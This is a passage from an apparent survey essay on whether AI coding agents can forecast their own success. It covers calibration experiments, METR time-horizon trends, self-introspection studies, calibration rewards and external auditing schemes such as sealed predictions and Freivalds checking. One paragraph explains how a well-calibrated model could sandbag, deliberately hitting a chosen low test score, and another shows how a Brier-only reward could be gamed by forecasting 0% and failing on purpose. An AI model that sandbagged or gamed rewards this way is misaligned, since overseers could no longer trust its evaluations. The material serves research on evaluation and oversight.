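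The *Darwin Gödel Machine* assumes that an agent that is better at coding tasks will also be better at improving itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption by comparing the scores that guided a search with the best results among each agent's descendants. For the *Darwin Gödel Machine* and a similar system called SICA, the correlation was between 0.27 and 0.44, so an agent's own score accounted for at most a fifth of the variation in how good its descendants became.

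Wang and colleagues' own system rates an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. The rating is the number of tests the clade has passed divided by the number it has taken. Suppose agent A passes 30 of 60 tests and its two children pass 12 of 60 each. Agent B passes 24 of 60, and its children pass 33 and 36. A itself scores higher than B, but A's clade has passed 54 of 180 tests (30%) and B's has passed 93 of 180 (52%), so the system is more likely to build the next agent from B. When Wang and colleagues gave more weight to ratings based on more tests, the system's ratings had correlations of 0.78 and 0.63 with descendants' best results on the two benchmarks.

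Wang and colleagues also prove that a system could reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions if it were given the exact performance of the agent eventually chosen from each clade. The proof assumes that only the final agent's performance matters, that tests are repeatable, and that searching for proofs uses no resources. The theorem provides no way to obtain this information, which concerns agents nobody has built yet. In practice, the system rates an agent without descendants only on its own tests, and has to build successors to get more evidence.

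In one comparison, three systems each started with an agent that solved 24 of 60 SWE-bench tasks, and each could run 800 tests. The *Huxley-Gödel Machine* produced an agent that solved 34, compared with 32 for the *Darwin Gödel Machine* and 30 for SICA, which kept running into errors. The two-task difference between the *Huxley-Gödel Machine* and the *Darwin Gödel Machine* is too small to show which method finds better agents, but the former used less than half as much processor time.

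In a longer run on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the agent's success rate rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. Because the same tasks were used both to guide the search and to measure the result, Wang and colleagues also tested the agent on unseen tasks from a related benchmark, SWE-bench Lite. There it scored 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for the original agent. The gain was 5.3 points instead of 8.2, but the tasks were also different, so selection bias may not explain the whole drop.

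### Extending a trend

To estimate what agents will be able to do before anyone builds them, forecasters can extend a trend in past test results. METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length means how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the model runs. METR tests each model on tasks of many lengths and fits a curve of the form

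P(success on a task of length t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where h is the time horizon and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If b = 1, an agent needs a horizon of 8 hours to have a 50% chance at a job that takes a person 8 hours. It needs a horizon of 32 hours for an 80% chance and 152 hours for a 95% chance.

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR reported that the horizon of leading models had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Since 2019, the doubling time was about seven months (207 days). The horizon grows about 17-fold in a year at the faster rate, but only about 3.4-fold at the slower one. If the best agents had a horizon of 4 hours today, they would reach 40 hours in about ten months at the faster rate and in nearly two years at the slower one.

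Forecasters also disagree about how to read the same data. *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, a doubling time of 110 days, and predicts slower growth again in 2026 or 2027. Sampling bounds such as Hoeffding's inequality don't account for this disagreement, because they apply to jobs drawn from one distribution and not to models that don't exist yet. An operator's next upgrade may also be better or worse than the trend, which describes the leading models on METR's tasks and not one agent on payroll repairs.

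The measurements become less reliable as models improve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the results depend more on choices in the analysis as the tasks become too easy for the best models. Correcting one mistake in the analysis reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models. The 89-day doubling time predates this correction. Reducing the last point of a two-year trend by 20% would lengthen that doubling time only to about 93 days, so the correction affects the estimate of the current horizon more than the estimate of its growth.

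METR warns on its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. These tasks therefore can't show whether any model has the 152-hour horizon needed for a 95% chance of completing an eight-hour job. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. In June, it published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but said they were not robust. METR also says it may take some time to measure a new model, or may not measure it at all.

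A forecast can also be too low. One group of researchers used data from 2019 to April 2026 to forecast models' time horizon, meaning the length of task they can do, without writing out their reasoning. Their median forecast was that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028, and they expected about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, by the same group, tests a model that OpenAI released in September 2026 and estimates its horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, though it could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. The estimate is rough because the model scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, which made the fitted curve less suitable.

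## How well language models predict their own success

Test results can show that the coding agent completes about 80% of repair jobs, but not whether it will complete the payroll job. To decide whether to accept that job, the agent needs a forecast for that job in particular. Researchers have tested such forecasts by asking language models how likely they are to succeed at a task and then having them attempt it.

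### Grading a forecast

A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it succeeds, so that it succeeds at 70% of the jobs it rates at 70%. It is overconfident if its average forecast is higher than its success rate. Discrimination is the separate ability to give higher forecasts to jobs it will pass than to jobs it will fail. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

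Suppose a model makes these forecasts for ten jobs:

| Forecast | 95% | 92% | 90% | 88% | 85% | 80% | 78% | 75% | 72% | 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail |

The model's average forecast is 82%, but it passes only four of the ten jobs, so it is overconfident by 42 points. Its forecasts still rank the jobs almost perfectly. There are 4 × 6 = 24 ways to pair a success with a failure, and the success has the higher forecast in 23 of them, which gives an AUROC of 0.96.

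A forecast can also be judged by the decisions it leads to. If each job pays $1 for success and costs $1 for failure, a job is worth accepting when its chance of success is above 50%. The model would accept all ten jobs and lose $2. Suppose the operator knows from earlier jobs that this model usually fails when its forecast is below 85% and succeeds about four times in five otherwise. The operator could then accept only the first five jobs and earn $3. A model that forecast 40% for every job would be perfectly calibrated here, but it would decline them all, and no correction to its forecasts could show the operator which jobs to accept.

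The Brier score measures calibration and discrimination together. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, so lower is better. Severe overconfidence can outweigh an excellent ranking, which is why the ten forecasts above score 0.36, while forecasting 40% every time scores 0.24.

### Forecasts before the work

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues had language models estimate how likely they were to know the answer to a question, and found that the models could predict which questions they would answer correctly. Most later research asked models for their confidence after they had answered, which is too late for an agent deciding whether to accept a job.

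In Barkan and colleagues' first experiment, models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families forecast their success on 1,140 short Python programming tasks, then attempted the tasks in separate runs. The researchers warned the models that failing a task after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. They also turned off hidden reasoning, because a model that could reason first might solve the task before giving its forecast.

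Every model overestimated its success rate, but most had an AUROC above 0.5, meaning they were better than chance at ranking the tasks they would complete above those they would fail. In general, newer and larger models were no better at this ranking. In the Claude family, however, more capable models were less overconfident and seemed to rank tasks better, though most still ranked them less well than several GPT and Llama models did.

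### Accepting work when failure is costly

In the second experiment, each model received nine job offers in a row. For each offer, it forecast its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it earned $1 for success and lost $1 for failure. Earlier offers and results stayed in view, so the model could learn from them.

Barkan and colleagues drew the jobs from 271 tasks that every model then in the study could solve and 193 that none could. They used all 512 possible patterns of solvable and unsolvable tasks across nine offers, so half the jobs were solvable, and a model that accepted everything or declined everything would earn nothing on average. A model with perfect forecasts would earn an average of 50 cents per offer, or $4.50 over all nine. The study left out tasks that only some models could solve, so these choices were probably easier than real ones, which include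 many borderline jobs.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted too many offers at first, but by the fifth it was accepting about half. Its profits rose because it declined more of the jobs it was less sure about, much as the operator did in the ten-job example. Its ranking of the jobs hadn't improved. GPT 4.1's confidence hardly changed over the nine offers, and it earned roughly nothing. Other Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 also learned to decline more often, while Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. At the ninth offer, all the models still forecast an average success rate above 50%, even though they had failed half the time.

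Barkan and colleagues tested whether the models acted on their forecasts. For each level of profit so far, they found the cut-off in predicted probability of success that best separated the offers a model accepted from those it declined. Nearly all decisions were consistent with these cut-offs. The cut-offs also showed that the models were averse to risk, which explains why a small fall in confidence could make a model decline many more jobs.

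The models received results only for jobs they accepted, so an overconfident model gets evidence of its mistake, but a model that wrongly declines every job never does. Self-AIXI had the same problem when it declined a repair it could have finished.

### Forecasts during long tasks

Barkan and colleagues' third experiment used 499 repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified. On each task, five OpenAI models and five Claude models could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command or some code. After each call, the model predicted whether it would eventually succeed.

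Most of the models' forecasts didn't improve as they learned more about each task, though the researchers had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only GPT 4o, the weakest model at these tasks, became much less overconfident. Only four of the ten models ranked tasks by their chance of success significantly better after submitting their work than after their first step. The Sonnet models' rankings improved early on because their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve, but then became worse than at the start as their confidence slowly rose on tasks they would fail. Models that reasoned before acting did no better than the others.

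A customer who asks for a progress report after four hours should therefore be careful about treating the agent's growing confidence as good news. But accurate self-assessment also has risks. *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) discusses several, including sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores below its ability on a test. Suppose a model can pass 50 of 100 tasks but predicts that it will pass 80. To score 40, it might deliberately fail half of those 80, chosen at random. It would then score about 25, which might be low enough to reveal the sandbagging, whereas a well-calibrated model could hit its target.

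### More recent coding agents

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested three newer models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of larger software repairs. For each task, a separate agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success. It could read the project's files but not run code. In one version it made its estimate before the work began, in another it reviewed the finished patch, and in a third it was instructed to look for bugs in the patch before giving its estimate.

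| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average forecast after reviewing the patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average forecast after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after reviewing the patch | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

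All three models ranked tasks by likely success slightly better before the work than after an ordinary review of the patch. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. The differences could also be due to chance. With only 100 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2-Codex's AUROC before the work runs from 0.50 to 0.75, so even its advantage over guessing is uncertain.

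These forecasts are poor by the Brier score too. The best GPT-5.2-Codex method scored 0.31, whereas forecasting the model's overall success rate of 35% for every task would have scored 0.23. The same simple forecast would also have beaten every method tested on the other two models.

An operator with past results can correct most of the overconfidence. Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling to GPT-5.2-Codex's reviews, fitting a curve that relates stated forecasts to actual success rates. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between forecasts and success rates within groups of similar forecasts, fell from 0.42 to 0.01. But Platt scaling keeps the forecasts in the same order, so it cannot improve a weak ranking. Because the AUROC is only 0.58, most of the corrected forecasts have to stay fairly close to 35%, and a customer can learn little from them about any particular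 job.

Kaddour and colleagues also had agents read records of unfinished work and forecast whether it would succeed. Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its actual success rate. It fell at least as much on tasks the model went on to solve as on those it failed. The Claude Sonnet models in Barkan and colleagues' experiment became more confident as they worked, but they were forecasting their own success, while these agents were told to look for signs of confusion in another agent's work. In both experiments, the Claude models were worse at telling successes from failures late in a task than early on.

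These models are no longer the strongest available, and some newer results are better. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that, on two sets of command-line tasks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 and 15 percentage points, compared with 38 and 41 for the small model Qwen3.5-9B. All the models lowered their forecasts on the harder set, but by less than their success rates fell. GLM-5.2's smaller error may be partly due to its higher success rate, which leaves less room to overestimate. A model that passes 90% of its tasks, for example, can overestimate its success rate by at most 10 points.

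### Predicting other things about oneself

Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025), in *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, asked 15 models to predict other features of their own answers. Their starting point was that a language model, unlike a universal program, cannot run itself internally to see what it would say. They gave the models three tests:

- **Associations.** The model lists five words it associates with a target word. In another session, it has to pick out the words it listed from a set of options. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 63% of the options.
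- **Refusals.** The model predicts whether it will answer each of about 1,000 questions, some of them about crime or other dangerous subjects. It then receives the question and judges whether its own response was an answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro's predictions matched these judgements only 32% of the time. Most models' errors were mainly cases in which they had predicted a refusal and then answered.
- **Difficulty.** The model sorts four exam questions from easiest to hardest for itself. The true order puts questions it answers correctly first and, within each group, those with shorter answers first. Large models ordered about 70% of pairs correctly, and small ones about 60%.

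Reasoning models answered more of the exam questions correctly than comparable models without reasoning (88.2% against 80.1%), but they were no better at predicting which questions would be difficult (68.3% against 68.7%). Across all three tests, o4-mini averaged 73%. Ezra and colleagues say the results suggest a "fundamental limitation" in how language models represent their own behaviour.

The scores are hard to interpret, though. Ezra and colleagues compare them with a 50% baseline for guessing, but most of the options in the association test were not on the models' lists. Always answering "no" would therefore have scored more than 50%, and perhaps more than o4-mini did. Ezra and colleagues also counted answers in the wrong format as errors, which penalised some models for reasons unrelated to self-prediction. The difficulty test avoids the baseline problem, and the large models did clearly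 better than chance on it.

Asking a model about its skill may also be less informative than observing its behaviour. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) gave four models 316 prediction tasks without worked examples. The tasks were based on 31 tables of data, and one was to predict from a medical survey whether someone has diabetes. Before each of the 31 main tasks, the models rated how well they expected to do, on scales from 1 to 5 and from 0 to 1, and predicted their own AUROC.

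These ratings were somewhat useful for predicting the results of GPT-4o, the strongest of the four models, but were unrelated to the smaller models' results. A better indicator was how widely a model's predictions varied from person to person. This spread accounted for about 60% of the variation in GPT-4o's performance across the main tasks, and about 27% for Llama-3.1-8B. A model that gave nearly everyone the same risk of diabetes, for example, usually did badly. An operator can measure the spread without knowing any of the right answers.

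Success on one task predicted success on others from the same table poorly. For GPT-4o mini, differences between tables accounted for only 19% of the variation in performance. A coding agent's success on one part of a payroll system may likewise be a poor predictor of its success on another, although Ren and colleagues didn't test repair jobs.

### Whether a model has privileged access to itself

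An agent might be able to predict itself using information that an observer of its behaviour lacks. In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on the same record to predict the first model's behaviour. The first model's predictions were more accurate. The researchers took this as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can use such information about itself.

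A language model may predict its own behavior well by working out what a similar system would do, without examining its own internal processes. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that other researchers found models are better at predicting models that resemble them. A model resembles itself most, and once the researchers accounted for this, models no longer had an advantage in predicting themselves.

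*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), by Song and colleagues, also provides evidence against privileged access. Models wrote sentences at different temperatures, a setting that controls how random the choice of words is. Each model then judged whether the temperature for its own sentence had been high or low, and other models judged the same sentence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that models were no better at judging their own temperature than that of other models. But temperature is applied only after the network has calculated its probabilities for the next word, so the network may have no internal record of it. The result doesn't rule out privileged access to other things, such as whether a task looks familiar.

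*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found evidence that models do have an advantage in explaining themselves. Researchers trained models to explain a target model's internal features and to predict the effects of changing its activations or removing parts of its input. The target model did this better than other models, including more capable ones. But the other models did better the more closely they resembled the target, so similarity could again explain part of the target's advantage.

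Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested more ordinary behaviour. In one example, the model Gemma misdescribed the numbers a short program could return in 26 of 30 attempts. After they renamed the program's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30. Training models to predict whether edits like this would change their behaviour improved their predictions substantially, even on kinds of prompts they hadn't trained on. But when Qwen3-8B was trained on data about Llama-3.1-8B, it predicted Llama's behaviour as well as Llama did, and the same was true with the models swapped.

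*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of whether an agent can predict its success before starting a job. The researchers trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict, from an exam question alone, whether Llama would answer it correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. The two models were also about equally accurate when they predicted Qwen's results, and in tests without training.

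Those percentages show no advantage for self-prediction and little predictive skill overall. Llama answers about 78% of such questions correctly, so always predicting that Llama would succeed would have been right about as often. When the models could also see the answer, Qwen predicted both models' results better than Llama did, probably because it could answer more of the questions correctly.

A record of past results helped most. Xiao and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B on the combined results of eight models. It judged each model's answers better than versions trained on that model's results alone, with an average AUROC gain of 0.041. It transferred well to models it hadn't seen, but less well to new sets of questions, where its probabilities needed correcting with a small sample of results.

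The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence on privileged access mixed. The best evidence so far suggests that a model is little or no better at predicting its own success than another model given the same record, so a payroll customer has no strong reason to prefer the coding agent's own forecast.

### Training for calibration

Ordinary training may encourage overconfidence. Reasoning models usually learn from a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a justified answer, and a confident mistake gets no extra penalty.

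Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty based on the Brier score. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and receives

R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is highest when q = p, and it is then p². For example, a model with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if it states 60%, but only 0.27 if it states 90%. Since p² increases with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

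Not every penalty for bad forecasts has this second property. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest model whose best answer has a 50% chance of being correct would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. It could earn 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. The model's calibration error was 0.37 with the ordinary reward and 0.03 with the new one, while accuracy was almost the same (63.0% and 62.1%). On six other sets of questions, the error was 0.46 with the ordinary reward and 0.21 with the new one, and the AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.68. The training therefore also improved the ranking, which Platt scaling can't do. However, an average gap of 21 points on unfamiliar questions is still large. *RL-ARC* (2026) describes a similar reward that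 also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

In these experiments, the model stated its confidence after answering. If the coding agent had to forecast its success before starting work, the reward could affect how it worked. Under the Brier penalty alone, it could forecast 0%, fail on purpose and receive a perfect score. Damani and colleagues' combined reward, which also rewards success, would largely prevent this. After a forecast of q, success earns 1 − (1 − q)² and failure earns −q². Success therefore earns 2q more, so the agent does better by succeeding after any forecast above 0%. Forecasting 0% and then failing earns nothing, while an agent that honestly forecasts its chance of success, p, expects to earn p².

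### Logical limits or poor estimates

None of these failures requires a logical limit to explain it. The undecidability results don't cover these experiments, because each one used a finite list of tasks with limited budgets. In Barkan and colleagues' first experiment, the model that did the task never saw the forecast, so it couldn't act like the contrary agent.

The errors also don't fit a contrary agent. An agent that reliably defied the forecasts it heard would fail after high forecasts and succeed after low ones, so its AUROC would be close to 0. Most of the measured values are above 0.5. The diagonal argument doesn't explain why forecasts would be too high more often than too low. Past results and better rewards both reduced the overconfidence, as one would expect if the models were simply estimating badly.

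Ezra and colleagues are right that a language model can't run itself internally, but this limit comes from its design, and an operator can give it a tool that runs a second copy. Zhang and colleagues call current models' abilities "quasi-introspection". They say the shortfall may also come from design limits, such as too few steps of computation, and that it doesn't follow from Kleene's theorem alone.

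A lack of computation is a more plausible obstacle. A model that reads a task description for a few seconds may not be able to work out how eight hours of repairs will go. The time hierarchy theorem rules out a shortcut that works for every program, but one might still exist for payroll repairs. If this lack is the main problem, forecasts should improve when models have more time to think. The reasoning models that Barkan and colleagues tested didn't forecast better on long tasks, but two of them had a reasoning budget of only 4,096 tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word), so larger budgets might still help.

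An operator could tell these explanations apart with an experiment. Suppose the coding agent does each of 1,000 jobs twice, starting from the same files each time. A forecaster predicts every result, but the agent sees the forecast in only one run. If the forecasts are accurate when the agent doesn't see them and wrong when it does, the agent's response is the cause. A better forecaster wouldn't fix this unless it could find forecasts that stayed correct after the agent saw them. If the forecasts are equally wrong in both runs, the forecaster is estimating badly or the results are partly random.

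Repeating each job several times would show how much of the outcome is random. If the payroll repair passes in 6 of 10 identical runs, a forecast of about 60% is as good as any forecast can be, even though it doesn't identify which runs will pass. To investigate the remaining errors, the operator could train the forecaster on some jobs and test it on new ones. If its forecasts improved, at least some of the errors came from poor estimation. The question could still be decidable if they didn't improve, because the experiment would have tried only one method on a finite list of jobs.

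## Handing the question to an external auditor

If the coding agent has no privileged access to its own chances of success, the customer may as well ask an external auditor, which could be a person, a testing firm or another program. Unlike an agent predicting itself, an auditor can keep its forecast from the agent until the job is over, so the contrary agent can't defeat the forecast by obtaining it and doing the opposite.

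### Sealed predictions

The agent can't respond to a forecast it hasn't seen, so the diagonal argument doesn't apply to one that stays in a sealed envelope until the eight hours are over. If the operator suspects that the auditor might swap envelopes, *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* suggests a cryptographic commitment, which binds the auditor to a forecast without revealing it. A common kind works like this:

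1. The auditor writes "pass" or "fail", followed by a long random number.
2. It runs this text through a hash function, a public calculation that turns any text into a short code and that nobody knows how to reverse. It sends the code to the agent and the operator.
3. After the deadline, it reveals the text, and anyone can recompute the code.

Without the random number, the agent could compute the codes for "pass" and "fail" and see which one matched. The auditor could change its forecast later only by finding a second text with the same code, and nobody knows how to do that for a good hash function.

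The auditor needs information as well as secrecy. If it predicts by simulation, it needs copies of everything the agent will read during the job, including test results and any random numbers. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* calls a system "input-monitorable" if a predictor can receive such copies as the inputs arrive, without doing anything drastic to the system. Software usually meets this condition. But an auditor that makes its forecast before the job starts can't account for new files the customer sends in the seventh hour.

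Some forecasts need much less than a simulation. The essay describes a program its author wrote, which asked people to press the G or H key in any order they liked and guessed each key from simple patterns in the earlier ones. It was right about 70% of the time.

The rules must also limit what the auditor may do to the agent. The essay describes a predictor that shoots its subject and then correctly predicts that the subject will stay on the ground. Similarly, an auditor that could switch off the coding agent could forecast "fail" every time and never be wrong.

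### How the agent can learn a sealed forecast

A sealed forecast may leak when somebody acts on it. Suppose the operator gives the agent a job only when the auditor forecasts a pass. The agent then knows the forecast as soon as it gets the job, and a contrary agent will fail on purpose. If the auditor forecasts a failure, the agent never gets the job, so the operator can check only the forecasts of a pass, all of which turn out to be wrong.

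The operator could assign the agent the job regardless of the forecast, but then the forecast wouldn't help decide who should do it. It could still be useful in ways the agent doesn't see. For example, the customer could have a second agent ready whenever the auditor expects the first to fail.

Like Scriven's subject, the agent might also work out the forecast if it has the auditor's program and data and enough computing time to run the program. The auditor can prevent this by using more computation than the agent has available or by keeping some of its data private. It can also forecast by tossing a fair coin, which makes it right half the time against any agent, however contrary, but also right only half the time about agents that would have been easy to predict.

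An upgrade can remove this protection. If the successor has a hundred times as much computing power, it may be able to run an auditor that its predecessor could not.

### Two devices that try to predict each other

An operator who doesn't fully trust the auditor might ask the agent to predict the auditor's answers while the auditor predicts the agent's. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) proves that the two cannot both be guaranteed to succeed, however much computing power they have.

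Let U be the set of possible histories of the universe. An inference device is a pair of functions on U. The setup function X(u) gives the device's configuration in history u, including the question it is considering. The conclusion function Y(u) gives its answer, 1 for "yes" or −1 for "no". Each answer occurs in at least one history.

A device infers a quantity Γ if, for every possible value γ, it has a setup x such that in every history with X(u) = x,

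Y(u) = 1 exactly when Γ(u) = γ.

The definition requires that, for each question of the form "Is Γ equal to γ?", some setup of the device guarantees the right answer. It covers observing, remembering and controlling as well as predicting. A device can satisfy it even if it was considering some other question and its answer was right by accident. The impossibility results are stronger because they hold even under this loose definition.

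No device can infer everything. If the question is "Will your answer be 'no'?", both answers are wrong. Adding a second device to handle the questions the first can't answer, and an overseer to choose between them, doesn't remove this limit, because the whole collection is also a device, with a final answer that it can't infer.

Two devices are distinguishable if every setup of one occurs together with every setup of the other in some history. This means that configuring one never restricts how somebody can configure the other. Wolpert's theorem states that two distinguishable devices cannot infer each other's conclusions. A short proof, applied to the auditor and the agent, goes as follows:

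1. If the auditor infers the agent's conclusion, it has a setup for the question "Is the agent answering 'yes'?" In this setup, its answer always equals the agent's.
2. If the agent infers the auditor's conclusion, it has a setup for the question "Is the auditor answering 'no'?" In this setup, its answer is always the opposite of the auditor's.
3. Because the devices are distinguishable, both setups occur together in some history. The two answers would then have to be both equal and opposite.

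The theorem would hold even in a finite universe with no chaos, and even for devices that could solve the halting problem. But it requires the devices to be distinguishable. If one device partly controls how the other is set up, the conflicting setups may never occur together, so each may be able to infer the other. Wolpert also defines strong inference, in which one device can force another into any setup and still answer correctly about the other's conclusion. No two devices can strongly infer each other, even if they aren't distinguishable.

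In a group of devices that are all distinguishable from one another, at most one can infer all the others. The operator could therefore use an auditor that infers every agent's conclusions, but none of those agents could infer the auditor's.

These results concern guaranteed answers, and the limits they set can almost disappear when answers only have to be probable. Wolpert measures accuracy by taking the best setup for each possible question and averaging over the questions, on a scale where 1 means always right and 0 means no better than guessing. He describes two distinguishable devices that infer each other with accuracy arbitrarily close to 1. In one version of his example, both devices have an accuracy of about 0.98 because the conflicting setups occur together in only 4% of histories.

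If the setups are statistically independent, the limit applies again. When each device has two equally likely setups, the product of the two accuracies is at most 1/4. Both can reach 1/2, for example by always being right about one question and guessing on the other. If one device is perfect, the other can do no better than guessing on average.

An operator who wants the agent and the auditor to check each other therefore has to accept some errors or restrict which questions they consider at the same time. If the operator needs a guarantee about the agent, the auditor has to check the agent without the agent also checking the auditor.

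### Auditors with stronger axioms

An auditor that uses a stronger theory could have an advantage over an agent that reasons by proof. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, an agent that uses a theory T can't prove that T is consistent. An auditor that uses T + Con(T), which is T with the added axiom "T is consistent", can prove T's consistency in one line.

If the agent uses PA, an auditor that reasons in ZFC can certify the agent's successor without simply assuming the conclusion. ZFC proves that PA is sound, and therefore consistent, so the auditor can prove that a successor which acts only on PA proofs of safety will install only safe changes. This avoids the Löbian obstacle for the agent, but the auditor has the same problem with ZFC. A second auditor could prove ZFC consistent by assuming that there is an inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size so large that ZFC cannot prove it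 exists. That auditor's theory would need a third auditor, and so on without end.

A customer who doubts the agent's theory T gains nothing from an auditor that uses T + Con(T). Any contradiction in T is also a contradiction in T + Con(T), so she can't reasonably be more confident in the auditor's theory than in the agent's.

The customer may have reason to be less confident in the auditor, T + Con(T), than in T. Suppose T is PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, so is T, because PA can't refute the new axiom. But T proves that PA is inconsistent, and therefore that T is too, so adding Con(T) produces a contradiction even though Con(T) is true. This can't happen if T is sound, because adding a true axiom to a sound theory gives another sound theory. A customer who believes that T's theorems are true can therefore accept T + Con(T), and the next theory built the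 same way, without taking a new risk. She does take a new risk by accepting the auditor if she believes only that T is consistent.

The agent and the auditor can't avoid the regress by certifying each other. Suppose a theory T proves that another theory S is consistent, and S proves that T is consistent. Then we can argue inside T as follows. If T were inconsistent, the contradiction could be checked in S, so S would prove that T is inconsistent. But S also proves that T is consistent, so S would be inconsistent, which contradicts T's proof that S is consistent. This argument gives a proof in T of T's own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem T is then inconsistent. The certification can therefore go in only one direction, as with Wolpert's devices.

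In 1939 Turing studied what happens when this process continues past every finite stage. He showed that for any true statement of the form "every whole number has property A", where a program can check A for each number, some continuation of the process proves the statement soon after the first infinite stage. But the right continuation depends on the statement, and an auditor can't know that the continuation's description defines a chain of such theories without already knowing that the statement is true. The auditor therefore can't use this method to find out which statements are true.

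The auditor's theory doesn't have to contain the agent's. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved that PA is consistent using methods mostly much weaker than PA, plus one principle that PA can't prove, a form of induction along a particular infinite ordering. A customer who finds this principle more convincing than PA gains some confidence from the proof. But every chain of auditors still ends with a theory that somebody accepts without a proof from another auditor.

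### Checking an answer with random numbers

An auditor can also be much weaker than the agent if it checks the agent's answer rather than the agent itself. Suppose the payroll job requires the agent to multiply two 1,000-by-1,000 tables of numbers, A and B. The agent returns a table, C, and claims it is the product AB. Each of C's million entries is a sum of 1,000 products, so recomputing C by the usual method takes 10⁹ multiplications.

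Rūsiņš Freivalds found a faster way to check C in the 1970s. The auditor makes a random list r of 1,000 zeros and ones, and tests whether

A(Br) = Cr.

The test calculates Br first, then multiplies the result by A. Multiplying a table by a list takes a million multiplications, and the test does this three times, so it takes about 3 million.

If C is correct, the two sides are always equal. If C is wrong, then AB − C has a non-zero entry somewhere, say in column j. With the other numbers in r fixed, changing the number in position j from 0 to 1 changes the product of that entry's row with r by the entry itself, so the product can't be zero both times. At least one of the two choices therefore exposes the error, and each test has at least a 50% chance of catching it.

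The auditor repeats the test 20 times with new random lists, which takes about 6 × 10⁷ multiplications, around a seventeenth of the work of recomputing C. The chance that a wrong table passes every test is at most 1 in 2²⁰, or less than one in a million.

The auditor must choose r after the agent has handed in C. If the agent knew r in advance, it could pick two columns where r has the same value, add 1 to an entry in one and subtract 1 from the entry in the same row of the other, and the wrong table would pass. This order is the reverse of a sealed prediction, where the auditor commits to its forecast before the agent acts.

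*Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1989) developed program checking into a general approach. According to a US research grant abstract on Grantome, a checker tests a program's output on one input, often by running the same program on related inputs. The checker gives a probabilistic guarantee for that input, even if the program makes mistakes on others. Formal verification would instead establish, before the program runs, that it is correct on every input.

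Checking C therefore shows that C is right, but not that the agent will multiply the next pair of tables correctly. The check also works because "the product of A and B" has an exact meaning, whereas "a payroll program that pays everyone properly" has no exact meaning until somebody writes down what everyone should receive in every case.

### Interactive proofs

In some cases the auditor needs to question the agent. Suppose the agent claims that two networks, each made of dots joined by lines, are different even if one ignores the dots' labels. With large networks, the auditor might be unable to try every way of matching the dots. It can proceed like this:

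1. It secretly picks one of the two networks at random and shuffles the labels.
2. It shows the result to the agent and asks which network it came from.
3. It repeats this 20 times and accepts the claim if the agent is right every time.
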